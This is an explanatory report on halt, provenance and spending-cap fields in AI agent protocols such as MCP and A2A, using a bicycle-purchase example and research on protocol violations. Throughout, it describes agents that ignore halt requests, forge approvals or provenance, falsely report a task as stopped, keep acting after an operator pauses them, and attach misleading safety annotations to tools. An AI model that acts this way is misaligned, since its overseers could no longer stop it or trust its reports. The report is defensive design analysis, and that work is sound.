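# Optional safety fields in agent protocols, and endpoints that ignore or forge them

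## What safety fields are and which endpoints can ignore them

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for someone, mostly by calling other software. Agents also call each other. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) describes an AI travel agent that helps a customer pick dates and then hands the booking to the airline's AI agent. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

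When two such programs belong to different organisations, they need a protocol, which is a published set of rules for which messages each side may send and in what format. Two examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. A message consists of fields, which are labelled slots that each hold a value. An endpoint is the program at either end of the exchange, whether it is an agent, a server that offers a tool, or the client that calls the tool.

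This report uses "safety field" to mean a protocol field intended to limit, stop or trace what an agent does. A halt field is a request that the receiver stop a task. A provenance field states who or what produced a message, file or action, and on whose authority. A quota field states a limit on calls, money, computing or time, or how much of that limit has been used. None of these fields has any effect unless the receiving program acts on it, and somebody else may have written that program.

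Take a buyer who wants a used bicycle delivered to her door for no more than 200 euros. She tells her own agent. Her agent delegates the purchase to a remote agent run by an online marketplace, and the marketplace's agent, once it has found a bicycle, subcontracts the delivery to a third agent run by a courier firm. The task carries a spending cap, a chain of origin and a right to halt. In an invented notation, which belongs to no real protocol, the first message might look like this:

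```json
{"task": "Buy a used bicycle and have it delivered",
 "taskId": "bike-7",
 "maxSpend": {"amount": 200, "currency": "EUR"},
 "origin": ["buyer", "buyer-agent"],
 "haltable": true}
```

The buyer controls the first of the three programs. Whatever she wants from the other two has to reach them as fields.

### Halt, provenance and quota fields

MCP's halt message is a short notice from the client. For the bicycle it would read:

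```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0",
 "method": "notifications/cancelled",
 "params": {"requestId": "bike-7", "reason": "Buyer changed her mind"}}
```

The request ID identifies the work to stop, and the reason is free text for a log or a screen. Under the draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, a server that receives this notice SHOULD stop processing, free the resources and send no response to the cancelled request. A server that discards the notice and keeps working can also send nothing, so the client can't tell from the silence whether the work has stopped. The Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to coding agents, also has an optional cancel notice, but its receiver can return a partial result or a standard "cancelled" error, according to *request cancellation stabilized* (2026). This is more informative than silence, but the receiver still fills in the answer itself.

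For provenance, the sample request with which the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced its July revision includes a field in which the client gives its own name and version. Adapted to the buyer's agent:

```json
"_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
          {"name": "buyer-agent", "version": "1.0"}}
```

The field above states who sent the message but not on whose authority. It is also only a claim, since any program can write "buyer-agent" there. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) defines authentication as a service that verifies a claimed identity, so the field alone does not authenticate the sender.

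A good specimen of a quota field comes from the ordinary web. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, an IETF draft still in progress, define two lines that a web server can attach to its answers:

```
RateLimit-Policy: "daily";q=1000;w=86400
RateLimit: "daily";r=120;t=7200
```

The first line sets a limit of 1,000 requests per day (86,400 seconds). The second shows that 120 requests remain for the next two hours (7,200 seconds). The party that sets this limit also receives the requests, so it can reject a client that exceeds it. By contrast, the buyer's agent states her 200-euro limit, but someone else does the spending, where she cannot see it.

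### Requirement levels, and three meanings of "mandatory"

Most internet standards use a few capitalised words to indicate how strongly they require a field. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows an implementer to ignore an item for valid reasons in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY marks an item as optional. The words have these meanings only in capitals, a convention that Polli and colleagues restate at the start of their draft.

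Under Bradner's definition of MAY, software without an option must be ready to work with software that has it, and vice versa, except for the feature the option provides. If the right to halt is a MAY, the buyer's agent has no ground for treating a marketplace's lack of a halt function as a fault, and its software must be able to work with that marketplace anyway. The buyer can still choose to trade elsewhere, because the rule covers only what software must be able to do. Bradner also restricts stronger words such as MUST to cases where programs could not otherwise work together or where some behaviour could cause harm, such as endless retransmission. A halt field seems a fair candidate on the second ground.

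Even MUST is ambiguous, because people use "mandatory" for three different demands. Two of them are that the software must contain a feature and that every exchange must use it. Schiller, recording the IETF's consensus on security, insists only on the first. He thinks a deployer can reasonably switch security off inside a closed network where it only slows things down, as long as the code is there if someone later needs it. In the bicycle example, "must contain" would require the marketplace's software to have a working halt function, which the marketplace could disable. "Must use" would require every delegated task to carry a cap and accept a halt.

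Peers must also refuse to deal with an endpoint that fails to comply, because the first two demands don't settle what happens to it. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) built such a refusal into a backup service in which machines with different owners store each other's files. A machine denies service to any peer that fails to send it an expected message, and no third party has to judge who was at fault.

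A MUST can even require a client to proceed when it might otherwise refuse. Under the draft by Polli and colleagues, clients MUST ignore a malformed rate-limit field, so they carry on as if no limit had arrived. Engineers call this failing open, as opposed to failing closed, where the client would stop. Failing open is sensible for a hint meant to spare clients some error messages. It would be a poor rule for the buyer's spending cap, because a misplaced comma would then remove the limit altogether.

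### Four kinds of endpoint and one halt message

To design their backup service, Aiyer and colleagues sorted machines into three classes by whether and why they deviate from a protocol. Altruistic machines follow the protocol exactly, even when deviating would benefit them. Rational machines deviate if and only if doing so increases their net benefit. Byzantine machines, whose name comes from older literature on fault tolerance, deviate in any way and for any reason. They may be misconfigured or misprogrammed, an attacker may have taken them over, or their owner may want to do damage.

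For safety fields, it helps to rename the first two classes and split the last. A compliant endpoint follows the specification. A self-interested endpoint complies when it benefits from doing so. A careless endpoint breaks the protocol unintentionally, through omission or bad engineering. An adversarial endpoint deliberately breaks or abuses the protocol, including by sending false fields. Aiyer and colleagues didn't need this split because their guarantees had to hold whatever the cause of a fault. The cause matters here because a bug report or test suite can help fix a careless endpoint but won't stop an adversarial one.

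Now suppose the buyer changes her mind, and her agent's halt reaches the marketplace's agent moments before it pays for the bicycle.

If the marketplace's agent is compliant, it stops, and passes the halt on if it has already engaged the courier. But if the requirement is only a SHOULD, an endpoint with a valid reason may finish the job and remain compliant, for instance when stopping would leave a payment half complete.

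A careless agent may have no code for handling the halt message, so it does not recognise the halt and the purchase goes through, although nobody decided to ignore it. Such omissions occur even when a specification marks the requirement as MUST, and in code that other developers copy. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) reports that MCP's specification required servers to sanitise the output of their tools (to strip out text that could act as a hidden instruction), but the protocol's own reference software did no sanitising. The paper cites the November 2024 version of the specification, so the finding dates from an early stage of the protocol.

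A self-interested agent ignores a halt when *g* > *p* × *s*, where *g* is its gain from completing the sale, *s* is the penalty for ignoring the halt, and *p* is the chance that somebody detects it. With a commission of 15 euros and a penalty of 100, it gains by ignoring the halt whenever the chance of detection is below 15 percent. With no penalty, it always gains. Aiyer and colleagues assume that in a tie a rational machine sticks to the protocol, since deviating takes some effort. That assumption fits halt fields badly, because obeying a halt requires writing and testing code to stop a half-finished purchase, while leaving that code out takes no effort.

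Detecting misbehavior can also be hard. Aiyer and colleagues consider it easy to catch a machine that signs a promise and later signs something that contradicts it, because its own signed messages are evidence against it. When a machine fails to send a message, there is no such evidence, only the two parties' conflicting accounts. Aiyer and colleagues also describe a protocol in which a machine may send either the proper message or a notice that time ran out. A self-interested machine can send the notice every time, and nobody can show that it was wrong to. The halt has the same weakness, because a machine that ignores it can claim it came too late, which is sometimes true.

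An adversarial agent can do anything, including confirming the halt, buying the bicycle anyway, and later producing a log in which the message never arrived. The careless, self-interested and adversarial cases can look identical to the buyer, because in each she owns a bicycle after trying to cancel the purchase.

The classes apply to agents better than the guarantees do. Aiyer and colleagues assume that a trusted authority decides who may join, that each member has a cryptographic identity, and that at most (*n* − 2)/3 of *n* machines are Byzantine. With three machines, that limit allows no Byzantine machines. Their design also relies on many machines checking the same computation, but in a chain of delegation no other agents repeat the marketplace agent's work, so none can outvote it.

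### Signals, enforcement points and the direction of a field

A signal is a field that has an effect only if the receiver chooses to act on it, such as a rate-limit field reporting that 120 requests remain. An enforcement point is a component outside the agent's control that can block, meter or end the agent's actions, such as a server that rejects the 121st request. In the rate-limit draft, Polli and colleagues describe their fields as hints, note that the fields do not prevent a client from sending requests, and advise servers always to have their own protection against resource exhaustion.

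In the bicycle purchase, the 200-euro cap in the task message is a signal. A prepaid card holding 200 euros, from a bank that declines any charge above the balance, is an enforcement point, and it works whether or not the marketplace's agent read the cap. But an enforcement point controls only what passes through it. For example, MCP's draft recommends that software enforce a maximum waiting time to limit the impact of a misbehaving peer. The buyer's harness, the program that runs her language model as an agent and passes on its tool calls, can do that without anyone else's cooperation. The timeout ends her agent's wait, but it doesn't stop the marketplace's agent from continuing to shop.

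Fields also differ in what they make a trusting receiver do. A restricting field, such as a halt or a lowered quota, makes the receiver do less. A permitting field, such as a claim that the order comes from the account holder or a label that marks a tool as "read-only", makes it check less or allow more. The distinction matters most when the field is false. A false halt keeps the buyer from getting a bicycle, whereas she loses money if an approval is false, so a receiver can usually believe a restricting field on weaker evidence than a permitting one. There are exceptions, because some work is dangerous or expensive to interrupt.

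A reported quota can protect a server or help overload it, depending on whether the figure is lowered or inflated. In one example by Polli and colleagues, a client with an allowance of 100 requests a minute has used 40 and sees 60 remaining. On its next request, the overloaded server reports only 20 remaining, and a client that follows the figure slows down. A malicious party between client and server could instead inflate the figure so that clients relying on it flood the server. A misconfigured server could cause the same problem by reporting too high a figure itself.

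The draft's rules for intermediaries, programs that relay traffic between client and server, reflect this asymmetry. An intermediary that is not part of the service and does not know how the service's quotas work SHOULD NOT make the stated quota more permissive. It MAY make the quota more restrictive if it understands the units and enforces the stricter limit itself. Removing the field counts as making the quota more permissive, which seems right for safety fields in general.

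Correct values can also mislead clients. The draft by Polli and colleagues gives the example of a policy that allows 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds, with all 10,000 units unspent and 10 seconds left. A client that divides the remaining units by the remaining seconds concludes that it may use 1,000 units a second, 100 times the policy's average of 10. The draft says that a server that cannot handle such a load should report a smaller allowance or a longer window, and that it can also add a second policy with a short window. The draft presents ceilings that clients set for themselves as a defence against a different problem, values that are wrong by accident or by design.

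### Where each field can fail along the chain

In the bicycle purchase the fields cross two boundaries, from the buyer's agent to the marketplace's and from the marketplace's to the courier's.

| Field | Dropped | Ignored | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to halt | The connection to the marketplace fails, or the marketplace's agent does not pass the halt on to the courier's | The marketplace's or the courier's agent reads the halt and carries on | Someone sends the courier's agent a halt the buyer never gave, or an agent reports a stop that did not happen |
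| Chain of origin | The marketplace's agent orders the delivery in its own name and leaves the buyer out | The courier's agent takes the job without checking who ordered it | The buyer's agent reports an approval she never gave, or the marketplace's agent names a buyer who ordered nothing |
| Cap of 200 euros | The marketplace's agent leaves the cap out of the subcontract | Either agent spends beyond it | The marketplace's agent raises the cap, or reports less spending than took place |

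Some of these failures involve no misconduct. Zheng and Zhang's formal models of agent protocols have a separate category for environment events, such as transport errors and expiring credentials, so that network faults are not mistaken for attacks. A halt lost when a connection breaks belongs in that category, and all three agents may be compliant.

The cap can fail even when every agent obeys the number it received. Suppose the cap is 200 euros and the bicycle costs 150. The marketplace's agent should give the courier's agent a cap of 50. If it copies the field unchanged, the courier's agent may spend 200, and the total can reach 350. Zheng and Zhang propose delegation monotonicity, the principle that an agent may hand on only a subset of the capabilities it holds, and they found no protocol that enforces it across successive delegations. Enforcing it would stop the marketplace's agent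 from writing 300 in the field, but not from copying 200, which is no larger than the original cap. Sharing permission to read a file doesn't use it up, but spending uses up a budget, so someone must subtract each purchase from the cap.

The buyer's halt may not carry across the second boundary, between the marketplace and the courier. In MCP, a client may cancel only requests that it issued itself. If the same rule applied here, the buyer's agent could not stop the delivery, because the request to the courier came from the marketplace. The marketplace's agent would have to send its own halt. Rosenberg and Jennings's requirements include a way for the invoking agent, the one that delegates, to terminate communications with the agent it invoked. But ending communications doesn't necessarily stop the work, and a courier already on the road may still complete the delivery.

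Each agent in a chain reports what the previous one reported, so the origin of the information becomes less certain with each step. Rosenberg and Jennings ask how an invoked agent can know that a confirmation came from the user and was not hallucinated by the invoking agent's language model. They conclude that protocols will need cryptographic assurance of this. Because of such hallucinations, a provenance field can be false even without an adversary. For example, the buyer's own agent can mistakenly tell the marketplace that she approved a bicycle she has never seen.

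## What agent protocols carry in 2026, and how strictly they require it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a way to halt a request and several ways to state where it came from, but its core has no field for a spending cap or any other quota. A lot of software depends on these rules. According to MCP's announcement of its 28 July 2026 revision, developers were downloading its main software development kits (SDKs, libraries for building clients and servers) close to half a billion times a month.

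The table lists what that revision specifies for each side, and what the receiver may do instead without breaking the rules. The row on tool annotations follows the previous revision, from November 2025.

| Field | Sender | Receiver | What the receiver may do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt notice (local connection) | Client MUST send it to cancel | Server SHOULD stop | Ignore it if the request is unknown, finished or impossible to cancel |
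| Closed response stream (web connection) | Client closes the stream to cancel | Server MUST treat this as a cancellation | Arguably finish the work, since stopping is only a SHOULD |
| Sender's name and version | SHOULD include them | SHOULD NOT rely on them for security | Process the request without them |
| Access token | Optional; where both sides support it, client MUST send it with every request | Server MUST validate it | Offer its tools with no authorization at all |
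| Tool annotations | Optional for the server | Client MUST treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server | Disregard them |
| Quota | No field in the core | None | None |

### Halting a request in MCP

A client and a server on the same machine communicate through stdio, the standard channels programs use to exchange text. The client cancels a request there by sending the notice from the bicycle example. Over the web, the server holds a response stream open while it works, and the client cancels by closing the stream. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the server MUST treat this disconnection as a cancellation.

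This MUST governs only how the server classifies the disconnection. The rule about stopping the work is a SHOULD and mentions only notices. A server MAY also ignore a notice about a request that "cannot be cancelled". The specification doesn't define that phrase, so the marketplace decides which purchases it covers.

A disconnection can also be accidental. If the buyer's phone loses signal in a tunnel, the marketplace's server must treat the break as a halt, even though she still wants the bicycle. Her client must then resend the request under a new ID, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). If the server had already paid the seller when the stream broke, and does not recognise the second request as a repeat, it may buy her a second bicycle.

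In MCP, a cancellation is a notification, which the receiver must not answer, so the client gets no confirmation that the work has stopped. A late result would show that the work continued, but the client SHOULD ignore any response that arrives after it cancels a request. This is reasonable for a web search that is no longer needed, but if the request was a purchase, the ignored response could be the receipt.

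Long jobs fall partly outside these rules. The July revision moves long-running tasks out of the core protocol into an optional extension, in which the server answers a request with a handle that the client uses to check on the job. The server can return a handle even if the client didn't ask for one in that request. Returning the handle answers the original request, and the core protocol allows halt notices only for requests that the client believes are still in progress. Once the marketplace has returned a handle for a three-day delivery, stopping that delivery therefore depends on the extension.

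### Names, tokens and the limits of provenance

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Overview*, clients and servers SHOULD identify themselves by name and version. These names are unverified and meant for display, logging and debugging, and programs SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions. MCP also reserves keys for optional trace context, a set of identifiers that lets engineers follow one request through several systems. A correctly formatted trace identifier is not evidence that a buyer ordered anything.

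MCP is much stricter about information that programs need to understand each other than about the sender's name. Every request MUST state the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server MUST reject a request that lacks either.

An endpoint can be stricter than the protocol. If a request needs a capability that the client has not declared, the server MUST return an error that lists what is missing. Clients declare their optional extensions among their capabilities, so a server could apparently require an extension for halts or budgets. The buyer's agent can also check the server, because every server MUST support a discovery call that returns its capabilities. Either check shows only that the other program declares support for the extension.

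Access tokens are stronger evidence than names because a third party issues them. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client first sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it and points the client to an authorization server. After the user approves the access there, the authorization server issues a token, which the client attaches to every later request. The MCP server MUST check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server. A token also has a scope, such as permission to read files, and the server SHOULD refuse requests outside that scope.

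Authorization is optional in MCP, so a marketplace that lets anybody call its tools still complies with the protocol. Web-based implementations that support authorization SHOULD follow the authorization rules, while stdio implementations SHOULD NOT follow them and instead take their credentials from the local environment.

Even with tokens, the buyer's authority does not pass beyond the marketplace. If the marketplace's agent forwards her token to the courier's server, that server MUST reject it because the authorization server issued it for the marketplace. This rule prevents servers from reusing their customers' tokens elsewhere, but it means the courier receives only the marketplace's credentials, and the claim that a buyer ordered the delivery is again unverified text.

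A smaller provenance field, the `iss` parameter, identifies the authorization server that issued a response. After the user approves access, the authorization server sends the client a code, which the client exchanges for a token. A client that deals with several authorization servers could send the code to the wrong one, so it compares `iss` with the server it meant to contact. Authorization servers SHOULD include the parameter, and clients MUST check it when it is present. If it is missing, a client rejects the response when the server has advertised support for `iss`, and otherwise proceeds without the check so that older servers keep working. The maintainers expect a future revision to turn the SHOULD into a MUST.

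### Tool annotations and their defaults

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool it offers. A March post on the official MCP blog explains the hints and gives examples of what a client might do in response (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | Question it answers | Default | What the opposite value invites a client to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation dialog |
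| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, can the change be destructive and not just additive? | Yes | Skip the warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes | Examine the output less closely |

A client should therefore assume that a tool without annotations changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. A hint changes the client's behaviour only when it differs from these defaults, and in all four cases the server is then claiming that the tool is safer than the client would otherwise assume. If a careless server omits its annotations, the user sees some extra dialogs, but a dishonest server gains by supplying false ones.

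The pessimistic defaults protect users only if clients apply them. According to the post, many servers come without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. The maintainers made annotations optional to keep servers easy to write.

A truthful annotation can still mislead, because none of the hints indicates whether a tool spends money. The maintainers advise servers to set `destructiveHint` to false on additive operations. Placing an order adds a record and deletes nothing, so a marketplace could label its purchasing tool non-destructive in good faith. A client that warns only about destructive tools would then give no warning before the buyer's 200 euros are spent.

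Under the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 rules for tools, clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Testing a client against that rule would be hard, because it doesn't specify any action. The MCP TypeScript SDK's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* has more practical wording, though not as a capitalised requirement: clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. Neither text defines a trusted server. According to the March post, most clients treat every installed server as trusted. Developers have disagreed since the first proposal about whether hints that clients can't trust are worth having.

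The confirmation dialog that the hints help control is only recommended. Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol, a human who can deny tool calls SHOULD always be in the loop. A client that automatically approves every call goes against this recommendation but doesn't violate an absolute requirement.

### Budgets, and what MCP cannot enforce

The July revision reserves metadata keys for the protocol version, capabilities, names, log level, progress, subscriptions and tracing, but none for money, calls or computing. A developer could define a private key, such as `com.example/maxSpend`, and the March post recommends private keys for trying out ideas. But it also warns that off-the-shelf clients will not read keys they don't recognize, and the marketplace's server presumably won't either. For now, the buyer's cap would have to be sent as an argument to a tool that accepts one,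 or written into the instructions.

The November 2025 revision required servers to limit the rate of tool calls, which protects the server but not the buyer's 200 euros. The July revision also requires web requests to carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway (a relay in front of one or more servers) can meter calls without reading the rest of the message. The gateway can use the header to count purchases, but not to tell how much each one costs.

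The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The principles include explicit user approval before a server may use the client's language model. The specification recommends, with the keyword SHOULD, that implementers build the consent flows and access controls themselves.

The concession is correct about consent, because no message format can make a program show its user a dialog. But some of the specification's SHOULDs could be requirements. MCP already requires servers to reject a request with no version number, and it could also require them to reject a purchase request with no spending cap. A client that carelessly omitted the cap would then fail immediately and visibly. The rule would not stop a dishonest client from making up a cap or a dishonest server from exceeding one.

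### What A2A specifies

In A2A, an agent describes itself in an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its interfaces and the security methods it accepts. Signing the card is optional, according to Zheng and Zhang. If the buyer's agent fetches an unsigned card directly from the marketplace's website, the encrypted connection gives some assurance about where the card came from. If a directory or another agent passes the card on, that assurance is gone, and whoever handled the card could have added skills to it. A signature would reveal the change, but it would not show that the marketplace has the skills it lists.

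A2A tracks each job as a task that moves from submitted to working and then to completed, failed or canceled. The buyer therefore receives a named final state, whereas under MCP the buyer receives no response after a halt. But the remote agent reports that state, so "canceled" is the marketplace's own account of what it did.

Zheng and Zhang also found that A2A's specification does not define the scope of a delegation, when an agent needs consent, what it must log, or when credentials expire. On their reading, a marketplace's agent can subcontract the delivery without passing on the buyer's limits and still conform to A2A.

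### AgentRFC's count of violations

Zheng and Zhang's AgentRFC paper, from March 2026, is an attempt to measure such gaps across several protocols. They sort every security property into one of four classes, depending on how the protocol's own specification treats it:

- *Spec-mandated*: the specification demands the property with a MUST, so a violation is non-conformance. Their example is MCP's demand that servers sanitise tool outputs.
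- *Spec-recommended*: the specification has a SHOULD, as with the expiry of MCP credentials, and a violation is a gap in hardening.
- *AASM-hardening*: the specification has no such requirement, but Zheng and Zhang's own security model (the AASM) does. A2A's lack of limits on delegation belongs here.
- *APS-completeness*: a whole layer of the protocol is too vague, judged against their six-layer model of what an agent protocol should specify (the APS).

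The researchers extract the requirements from each specification (for MCP, 37 clauses from eight documents) and turn them into a formal model. A program called a model checker then explores every state the model can reach, looking for one that breaks a security principle. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there, and the researchers replay those steps against real software.

Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols (MCP, A2A, the Agent Client Protocol for code editors, and two less established ones) against eleven principles and report 33 violations in the specifications. They apparently did not test all 55 pairs of protocol and principle, since they describe one protocol as failing four of seven checked principles. The total also mixes the four classes, counting both protocols that break their own rules and protocols that lack a rule Zheng and Zhang think they should have. The second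 kind of violation may well be more important for safety, but it is a criticism of the design, and someone with a different list of principles would get a different number.

The results are preliminary, as Zheng and Zhang say. Their models contain only two or three agents and two capabilities, and people had to interpret the specifications by hand. Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests on real software but are withholding the specific findings until the developers have had time to respond.

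Their best-known example, the missing output check in MCP's reference kit, relies on an accurate quotation. The November 2025 revision still lists sanitising tool outputs as something servers MUST do, along with validating inputs, controlling access and rate-limiting calls.

It is less clear whether the kit violates the clause. The MUST binds servers, and the kit is a library for building them, so a developer could add the check in their own code. The rule also doesn't define "sanitize". The word has a fairly settled meaning for web pages, such as removing executable code, but in text that a language model will read, the dangerous part may be an ordinary English sentence. The maintainers acknowledged in their March post that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. It is hard to see what test a server would have to pass. Zheng and Zhang have shown that a widely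 copied kit doesn't help developers meet a mandatory requirement, which is useful to know but weaker than a clear case of non-conformance.

Their work on combined protocols is more relevant to the bicycle. Deployments often connect MCP to A2A through a bridge, a program that translates requests from one protocol into the other. Zheng and Zhang modelled five such combinations, wrote 21 properties that should still hold after the protocols are connected, and found that 20 did not. In one pattern, an operation needs consent under the first protocol but reaches its target through a second protocol that has no way to represent consent. A halt or a cap could be lost in the same way if the second protocol has no field for it. These results are again about small models, and the counterexamples are not yet public.

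### Internet-Drafts on intervention and emergency stops

Several people have proposed halt mechanisms to the IETF as Internet-Drafts. An individual draft is not a standard. It expires within six months, and its status notice states that it should be cited only as work in progress. Some drafts also contain errors. One states that MCP's specification has no normative security requirements, but the four MUSTs for servers contradict this.

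*Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu et al., July 2026) is a draft about AI agents that manage telecommunications networks. It argues that no standard protocol lets operators intervene when an agent misbehaves (by immediately suspending its task, for example) or recover afterwards. Operators instead kill the agent's process, revoke its keys, suspend its account or block its network traffic. These methods can be effective, but killing a process preserves none of the agent's work, leaves no trace of what happened and can't stop just one task.

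Some software for building agents does better. The draft's examples include LangGraph, which can pause an agent and resume it after a human responds, and a Microsoft toolkit with a kill switch. But only code inside the framework can use LangGraph's pause, and nobody has shown that Microsoft's switch works across frameworks. Wu and colleagues also find that OpenTelemetry, the tracing system for which MCP reserves its trace keys, records what an agent did but cannot mark a step as suspended and awaiting approval.

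MCP's cancellation notice is a published way to ask for an immediate stop, but only the client that made the request can use it, and the server does not have to reply. It therefore does not contradict the draft's claim. Wu and colleagues want an interface through which an authorised outsider can intervene and "receive a guaranteed response", with options ranging from a gentle redirection to a hard stop. Their draft does not propose such a protocol; it seeks agreement on the requirements first. A specification could require the response, but something other than the agent's own code would have to guarantee it.

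Howlett (2026), in *The Covenant*, does propose a protocol, in an individual draft that expires on 10 December 2026. Its emergency stop has three levels. *Suspend* pauses the agent and preserves its state. *Terminate* ends the session and rolls back unsettled transactions or flags them as interrupted. *Halt* stops everything immediately, with no orderly shutdown, and blocks new copies of the agent until someone with sufficient authority lifts the order. Each command also has a scope, which can be a single agent or every agent in a jurisdiction. The issuer signs the command, and a ledger records it. Adapted to the bicycle, and shortened, a command might read:

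```json
{"stop_command": {
   "level": 0,
   "scope": "/org/marketplace/instance/bike-agent",
   "reason": "Buyer changed her mind",
   "issued_by": "/org/marketplace",
   "signature": "..."}}
```

The marketplace has to issue this command, because under Howlett's rules nobody may stop an agent outside their own branch of the hierarchy. The buyer can suspend her own agent, but to stop the marketplace's she would have to persuade the marketplace or an authority above it. MCP instead gives the right to cancel to whoever made the request. Howlett's rule is more useful than MCP's to a regulator facing a dangerous system, but less useful to a customer who has changed her mind.

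A receiver can use a signature to reject a forged stop order, but it can still ignore a genuine one. Howlett proposes keeping the control system out of the agents' reach and giving every registered agent a signed badge. If an agent ignores an order, the authority revokes its badge, and participating gateways and payment services must then refuse to deal with it. Participation is voluntary, and Howlett acknowledges that the scheme depends on most of the market's infrastructure checking badges.

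## The case that a field an adversary can ignore is not a safety control

### The evil bit

Sceptics argue that a safety field is not a safety control, because a hostile program can ignore it or fill it in falsely. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), an April Fools' joke, makes the same point by proposing that attackers label their own attacks.

Data crosses the internet in packets, each of which begins with a header. One bit of the header in version 4 of the Internet Protocol was unused, so Bellovin assigned it to mark whether a packet is part of an attack (1) or harmless (0). Under his specification, attack programs MUST set the bit to 1. Firewalls MUST drop every incoming packet with the bit set to 1 and MUST NOT drop any other. A computer that receives a packet with the bit set to 0 SHOULD assume that it is harmless and take no defensive measures.

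The joke is that the first MUST applies to attackers, the people least likely to comply. Honest senders and attackers would both send a 0, so the 0 would carry no information. A firewall that followed the rules would be worse than one that did not support the bit, because it would have given up its other checks. The equivalent in the bicycle purchase would be a field in which the marketplace's agent promises not to overspend.

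The evil bit is an extreme case, though. Only an attacker ever has reason to set it to 1, so the scheme depends entirely on attackers identifying themselves. A halt field can do some good whenever the receiver has no particular interest in continuing. The scheme also assumes a packet is harmless if the bit is unset, whereas MCP's defaults for tools are cautious. The joke proves that a label is worthless when it depends on an attacker's honesty, but it doesn't prove the same of a request that some receivers would honour.

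Bellovin's deadpan security section warns that firewalls will fail if "faulty components" do not set the bit. The joke is that these components leave it unset on purpose. The serious version of the argument also has to account for agent software with real faults.

### The argument, premise by premise

The sceptics' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety control must hold against the endpoints that cause the harm.
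2. Those endpoints choose whether to obey the field.
3. So the field does not bind them, and it is not a safety control.

The first premise works as an objection to safety fields in general only if most harm is intended, and there is a good deal of evidence that agent software misbehaves without anyone intending it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare the descriptions of 19,200 MCP tools with their code, and found a mismatch in 9.93 percent. Some mismatches may be deceit, but the researchers also point to stale documentation and to features that changed after they were described. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six agent frameworks and found that actions could go ahead after an operator had paused or stopped a run, with no attacker involved.

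The case for a safety field depends on how much of the damage is deliberate, which a count of faults doesn't measure. Suppose that adversarial endpoints cause a fraction *a* of the harm and never obey a halt, while the others obey with probability *o*. The halt can then prevent at most (1 − *a*) × *o* of the harm. If *o* is 0.5, that is 40 percent when *a* is 0.2 and 2.5 percent when *a* is 0.95. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the field's value depends on *a*, which the sceptics assume is close to 1.

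The sceptics' best reply is that *a*, the share of harm that is deliberate, can change. Attackers look for the weakest defence, and if buyers come to rely on halts, a dishonest marketplace has more to gain by ignoring them. A low share today may only mean that few people have tried yet.

The second premise is wrong about careless endpoints, because an agent with no code for halts doesn't choose to ignore one. But the halt doesn't stop that agent either, so sceptics can argue instead that a field works only if the receiver has working code for it and runs that code, and the sender can ensure neither. This argument covers more cases, but it is a less serious objection, because developers can test for missing code and add it.

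A self-interested endpoint can choose to ignore a safety field, but it obeys when the expected penalty exceeds its gain from ignoring it. A sceptic can answer that the penalty is then what constrains the endpoint. That seems right, but the penalty still depends on the field, because nobody can penalise the marketplace for ignoring a halt that the buyer had no way to send.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as a control. If a control is anything that reduces expected harm, a field that half the careless endpoints comply with is a control, so the sceptics need a stricter definition.

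### Anderson's reference monitor

Computer security has had such a definition since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the work of an expert panel for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Manufacturers had presumed that any violation would be an accident, so the existing controls served "to contain accidents or errors". They could not stop a user who had legitimate access and wanted to read other people's secrets.

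Anderson argues that a system designed to contain accidents offers little protection once somebody attacks it. He never claims that most harm is deliberate. He counts accidental leaks of classified information among the serious problems, but thinks well-understood techniques can largely solve them. His argument supports the first premise better than a guess about how most harm arises would.

The argument also applies fairly well to agents, since they too connect parties with no reason to trust each other. Anderson already worried about networks, where one computer accepted another's messages on the "questionable basis" that the other was secure. A malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise them all.

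His proposed solution was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. It must meet three conditions:

- *Always invoked.* If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security system and must themselves meet the conditions.
- *Tamper-proof.* A program that can alter the check can authorise itself.
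- *Small enough to verify.* Analysts must be able to test the monitor completely, or they have no basis for saying that it works.

Anderson gives the HIS 635 computer as an example of a real system that failed. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program called on the operating system for input and output. The operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

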